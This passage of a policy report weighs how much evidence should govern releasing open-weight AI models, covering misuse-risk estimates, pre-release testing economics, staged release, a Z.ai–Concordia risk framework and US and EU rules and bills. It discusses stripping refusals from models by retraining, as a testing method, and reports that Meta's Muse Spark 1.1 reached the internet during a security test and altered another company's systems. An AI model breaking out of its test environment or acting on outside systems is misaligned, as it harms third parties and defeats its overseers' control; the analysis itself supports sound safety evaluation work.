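The table uses Righetti's ranges for science and technology graduates, before any help from advanced AI, to estimate how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. It treats the factors as independent and measures each range by the ratio of its highest value to its lowest, so a range from 1 to 100 counts as much as one from 10 to 1,000.

| Factor | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty | What could narrow the range |
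|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates with the money to try | 10–40 million | 3% | Education and income data |
| Able to build a known virus | 0.1–4% | 21% | Laboratory trials with harmless viruses |
| Able to overcome practical obstacles | 10–70% | 6% | Authorised tests of DNA screening |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.003–0.3 | 33% | Police and intelligence records |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 10–40% | 3% | Very little that is safe to test |
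| Deaths in an epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 33% | Data on natural outbreaks, though these vary widely |

Two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from how many people would try and how many would die. With all six factors uncertain, the highest plausible estimate is about 2,900 times the lowest. A perfect laboratory trial would be worth having, but it would only reduce that ratio to about 1,200, so it could not settle the size of the risk.

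Public records undercount attempts because they miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that people abandoned. Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century involving the poison ricin, roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Governments could narrow this range by opening their records to cleared researchers, even if only totals were published.

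The number of deaths is uncertain for a different reason. Past pandemics are well documented, but some killed far more people than others, and more research can't remove that variation.

The factors Righetti multiplies don't include the share of attackers who would choose an open model, or how much better they would do with it than with their next-best tool. Nobody has good figures for either. A four-group trial could measure the difference in success, but not the share who would choose an open model, because volunteers don't fear being caught.

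## How much evidence should a decision to release or restrict require?

People who accept the same estimate of a model's added risk can still disagree about whether to release the model. The size of the risk is a factual question, but setting the burden of proof means choosing who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if it is inconclusive.

Suppose a trial finds that a new open model raises novices' success by 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2 to 8, and that officials will tolerate an increase of up to 5 points. If they restrict a model only when the evidence shows that the increase exceeds 5 points, they must allow this release, because the true increase could easily be smaller. If they instead require evidence that the increase is within the limit before allowing a release, they must restrict this model, because the increase could be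 as high as 8 points. When the evidence is this imprecise, most decisions depend on which rule officials use.

### Restricting only after demonstrated harm

Nvidia and Microsoft led the company letter of 24 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. In the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the signatories ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. They accept that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but point out that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They add that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure, and that early restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

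The benefits of open models are also easier to observe than the risks. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American closed models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. These figures would overstate the harm from delaying one new model, though, because businesses could keep using the older open models and would miss only the new one's improvements.

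Some opponents of restrictions also distrust the motives behind them. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from extra scrutiny of open ones. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

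The main weakness of the signatories' standard is that it refers to "harms" rather than risks. A test can demonstrate a risk before release, but harm happens afterwards, when nobody can withdraw the weights. Investigators also often fail to identify the model behind an attack, so real harm might never count as demonstrated. However, the signatories also support rigorous evaluation. If they would accept a worrying test result as grounds for action, they are closer to their critics than the letter's wording suggests.

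### Testing before an irreversible release

Amodei answered the letter in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He opposed a ban on open weights. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In his view, whether open models pose a greater risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

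His best argument is that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. If he is right, waiting for demonstrated harm could be disastrous. But this imbalance is a prediction, and he wants tests to settle whether it is correct.

In his July post, Amodei made developers responsible for producing evidence but did not specify what should happen if the results were unclear. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his 30 November outline for legislation went further by including independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models.

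Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also calls for the same reviews for open and closed models in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He considers the objection that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards, and replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. That reply is weak because the developer of a closed model can still monitor users and close their accounts. A better answer is to test the open model with its safeguards removed.

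MacCarthy is more convincing on enforcement. He points out that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A ban would therefore make a dangerous open model harder to find and use, and not only for law-abiding users, as critics claim. It would not stop an attacker who had already downloaded the model and owned suitable hardware, so a ban would work far better before publication than after.

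No trial can show that a model adds zero risk, so requiring developers to prove safety would amount to a ban unless officials stated how much added risk they accept. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's proposals, warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. It recommended regulating models by their capability and risk instead of by openness alone.

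### Staged and conditional release

A developer can also release a model in steps and publish the weights only if the model meets certain conditions. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter conditions for more advanced models. They suggest that some weights might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes.

They object to developers deciding alone, citing gpt-oss as an example. OpenAI used its own internal standards and compared the model with others already available, a baseline they call a moving target. They say OpenAI did this without external oversight. That is slightly unfair, because METR reviewed the methods, but METR had no power to stop the release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

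Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai opened access more widely through its own service, and finally it published the weights. Until it published the weights, Z.ai could still have restricted or withdrawn the model.

Giving weights to approved users is riskier than offering a hosted service, because a single leak has the same effect as publication. Developers may eventually be able to train a model in modules and publish it without the most dangerous ones. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on this approach, but researchers have so far demonstrated it only at small scale.

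### When does it pay to delay?

We can weigh the cost of waiting against the harm a test might prevent. The figures in this example are invented. A developer has finished an open-weight model that would bring the public $100 million of benefits a month for a year, until better models replace it. If the model is dangerous, publishing it would also cause $10 billion of added harm. A test would take two months and cost $20 million. It would catch a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10 per cent of the time. The developer would never publish a flagged model.

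If there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, the expected benefit of testing is:

*harm prevented = chance of danger × chance of catching it × harm = 0.05 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $400 million*

Against this, the two-month delay costs $200 million in lost benefits and the test itself costs $20 million. The test also has a 13.5 per cent chance of flagging the model, rightly or wrongly, in which case the public loses the remaining $1 billion of benefits. That adds an expected $135 million, for a total cost of $355 million. Testing first is therefore worth $45 million more than releasing at once.

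The table shows the expected value of each choice, in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Test first | Never release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 853 | 0 | Release now |
| 5% | 700 | 745 | 0 | Test first |
| 10% | 200 | 610 | 0 | Test first |
| 20% | −800 | 340 | 0 | Test first |
| 50% | −3,800 | −470 | 0 | Never release |

With these figures, testing is the best choice if the chance of danger is between about 4 and 33 per cent. Two people who agree on the method could still choose differently if one thinks danger is much more likely.

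Testing is valuable mostly because the release is irreversible. If the developer could withdraw the model as soon as problems appeared and limit the harm to $1 billion, testing would prevent only $40 million of expected harm, far less than the test costs.

The value of testing also depends on how good the test is. At a 5 per cent chance of danger, a test that caught only half of dangerous models would be $90 million worse than immediate release. A test that leaves the model's refusals in place could easily be that poor. If a hosted service provided 60 per cent of the benefits during the two months, testing would be better than immediate release by $165 million instead of $45 million.

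Developers often argue that someone else will publish an equivalent model anyway. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival does so on the same day, with the same benefits and dangers. The expected harm prevented by the test then halves to $200 million. The public's expected loss from the delay also halves, because the rival's model might provide the same benefits in the meantime. This reduces the total cost of testing to $187.5 million, which is still $12.5 million less than the harm prevented. Testing would seem not to justify its cost if only the reduction in prevented harm were counted.

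A developer that delays its release may lose customers to a rival. Its view that waiting is pointless may therefore be correct for its business, even if waiting would benefit the public. If the rival's model would appear six months later, for example, the delay would give defenders six months to prepare.

In real decisions, estimates of the harm are very uncertain, so officials can instead work out how large the harm would have to be to justify the test. At a 5 per cent chance of danger, the test is worth running if the harm would exceed about $8.9 billion. Experts may find it easier to judge whether a release could do that much damage than to give an exact figure. People who especially want to avoid a catastrophe would also test at lower chances of danger than this calculation suggests.

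### Thresholds fixed in advance

If a company sets its pass mark after seeing the results, it can choose one that its model meets. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, published a more systematic approach in November 2026. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases the decision on four factors:

- what the model could do after an attacker retrained it;
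- who could use it to cause harm;
- where and under what controls people would run it;
- how well society could withstand the resulting attacks.

A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb. A model might therefore be too dangerous to release today but acceptable after governments improve DNA screening.

Z.ai and Concordia AI distinguish four groups of users: ordinary people, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like an AI company's. Publishing the weights gives all of them access at once. The best-equipped group can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else, so a developer has to test for what that group could achieve. Z.ai and Concordia AI therefore recommend a lower threshold for treating a capability as dangerous in an open model than in a closed one.

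Each model then goes into one of three zones. The developer publishes a green-zone model in full, restricts or stages the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspends the release of a red-zone model. Yellow-zone models are the hardest to handle because many of the usual precautions, such as monitoring users, stop working once the weights are public.

Under the framework, a developer should also retest the affected parts of a model after a material change to its training data, later training methods, architecture, ability to use tools or act as an agent, or method of release. Moving from a hosted service to public weights changes the method of release, so a model that passed as a hosted service would need another evaluation before its weights were published.

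After publication, other people can make changes that the developer may not know about. New agent software could make an old model more dangerous without altering its weights. Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend periodic reviews of whether small increases across releases have changed the appropriate threshold. But if a review places a published model in the red zone, people can use the finding only to strengthen defences and make better decisions about later models.

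The framework has one serious weakness. It recommends a "holistic judgment" across the four factors instead of a separate test for each, which leaves a developer room to explain away a bad result. Outsiders could hold the developer to a more specific rule, such as this invented one:

*Testers will remove the refusals from the new model and from the best existing open model, and give both the same further training. If the new model completes a defended cyber range in more than half of its attempts, and the older one in fewer than a tenth, the developer will withhold the weights for 90 days while defenders use the hosted version. If the result is too close to call, the same delay will apply.*

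The last sentence settles who bears the burden of proof before anyone knows whom that will favour. The fixed numbers are also more precise than the NTIA's 2024 grid. A fixed rule can become outdated as tests get easier, so the developer should be able to revise it, but only before seeing the new model's results.

### Who can produce the evidence?

Developers have the best access to a model before its release. They know what was in the training data, can retrain the model freely and may have versions without the safeguards. They also have the strongest interest in a favourable result.

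Government testers depend on developers' cooperation until a model's weights are public. CAISI has agreements to test models before release with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The list does not include Amazon, which released the open-weight model Ergo in December, or any Chinese developer. After release, CAISI and the UK's AISI can download an open model and retrain it without permission, which gives them better access than they usually have to closed models. But results obtained after release can only inform later decisions.

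Independent testers likewise need the weights, as well as query access, to estimate the worst case before release. The framework recommends such full-access audits because querying alone can establish only a minimum for how dangerous a model might become after someone modifies it.

More outside testing may be coming. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the Trump administration and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is voluntary, and an auditor may hesitate to recommend that the company that hired it delay a product. To inform decisions about open weights, the auditor would also need enough time to retrain the model before its weights are published.

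The largest gap is in China, whose developers make the most capable open models. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on testing because preventing AI-enabled biological weapons is in its own interest. MacCarthy suggests requiring developers to comply with American safety rules to access the US market, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to take part.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

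In the United States, Trump requested a voluntary 30-day review in June 2026. In August, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the resulting framework covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks. The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told AI companies at the time they were considering adding open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check its terms.

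During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of that model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this plan is no reason to test the successor less rigorously.

Reviews of closed models can still provide early warning, since open models usually catch up within months. But these reviews do not show what a particular open model can do after retraining. Adding open models to a voluntary review would also have little effect on Chinese developers. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the review relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

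The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relieves open-source models of some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company that modifies a model and significantly changes its capabilities or risk can become legally responsible for it as a provider. None of these duties sets a test result above which a developer must keep the weights private.

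### Bills before Congress

Several American bills would replace voluntary reviews with binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a fourth, the American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency (NSA) a role.

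| Bill | Who would test models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block unacceptably dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
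| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |

Hashim and colleagues mention no separate treatment of open weights in the first three bills, so whether these powers would apply to open models depends on how each bill defines the models it covers. The government would also have to use these powers before an open model is published.

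The bills differ in what would happen when evidence is missing. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release its model without approval, so a slow or difficult test would delay release. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline, even if testing was unfinished.

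Two narrower proposals fit open weights poorly. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, which no developer can do for copies on other people's machines. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would also cover only systems that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it might not apply to a newly published free model. The China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. That might protect federal computers from flaws in those models, but attackers could still download the models.

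Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may find some Republican support for regulation, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the lags measured in 2026, they would probably match today's best closed models well before then.
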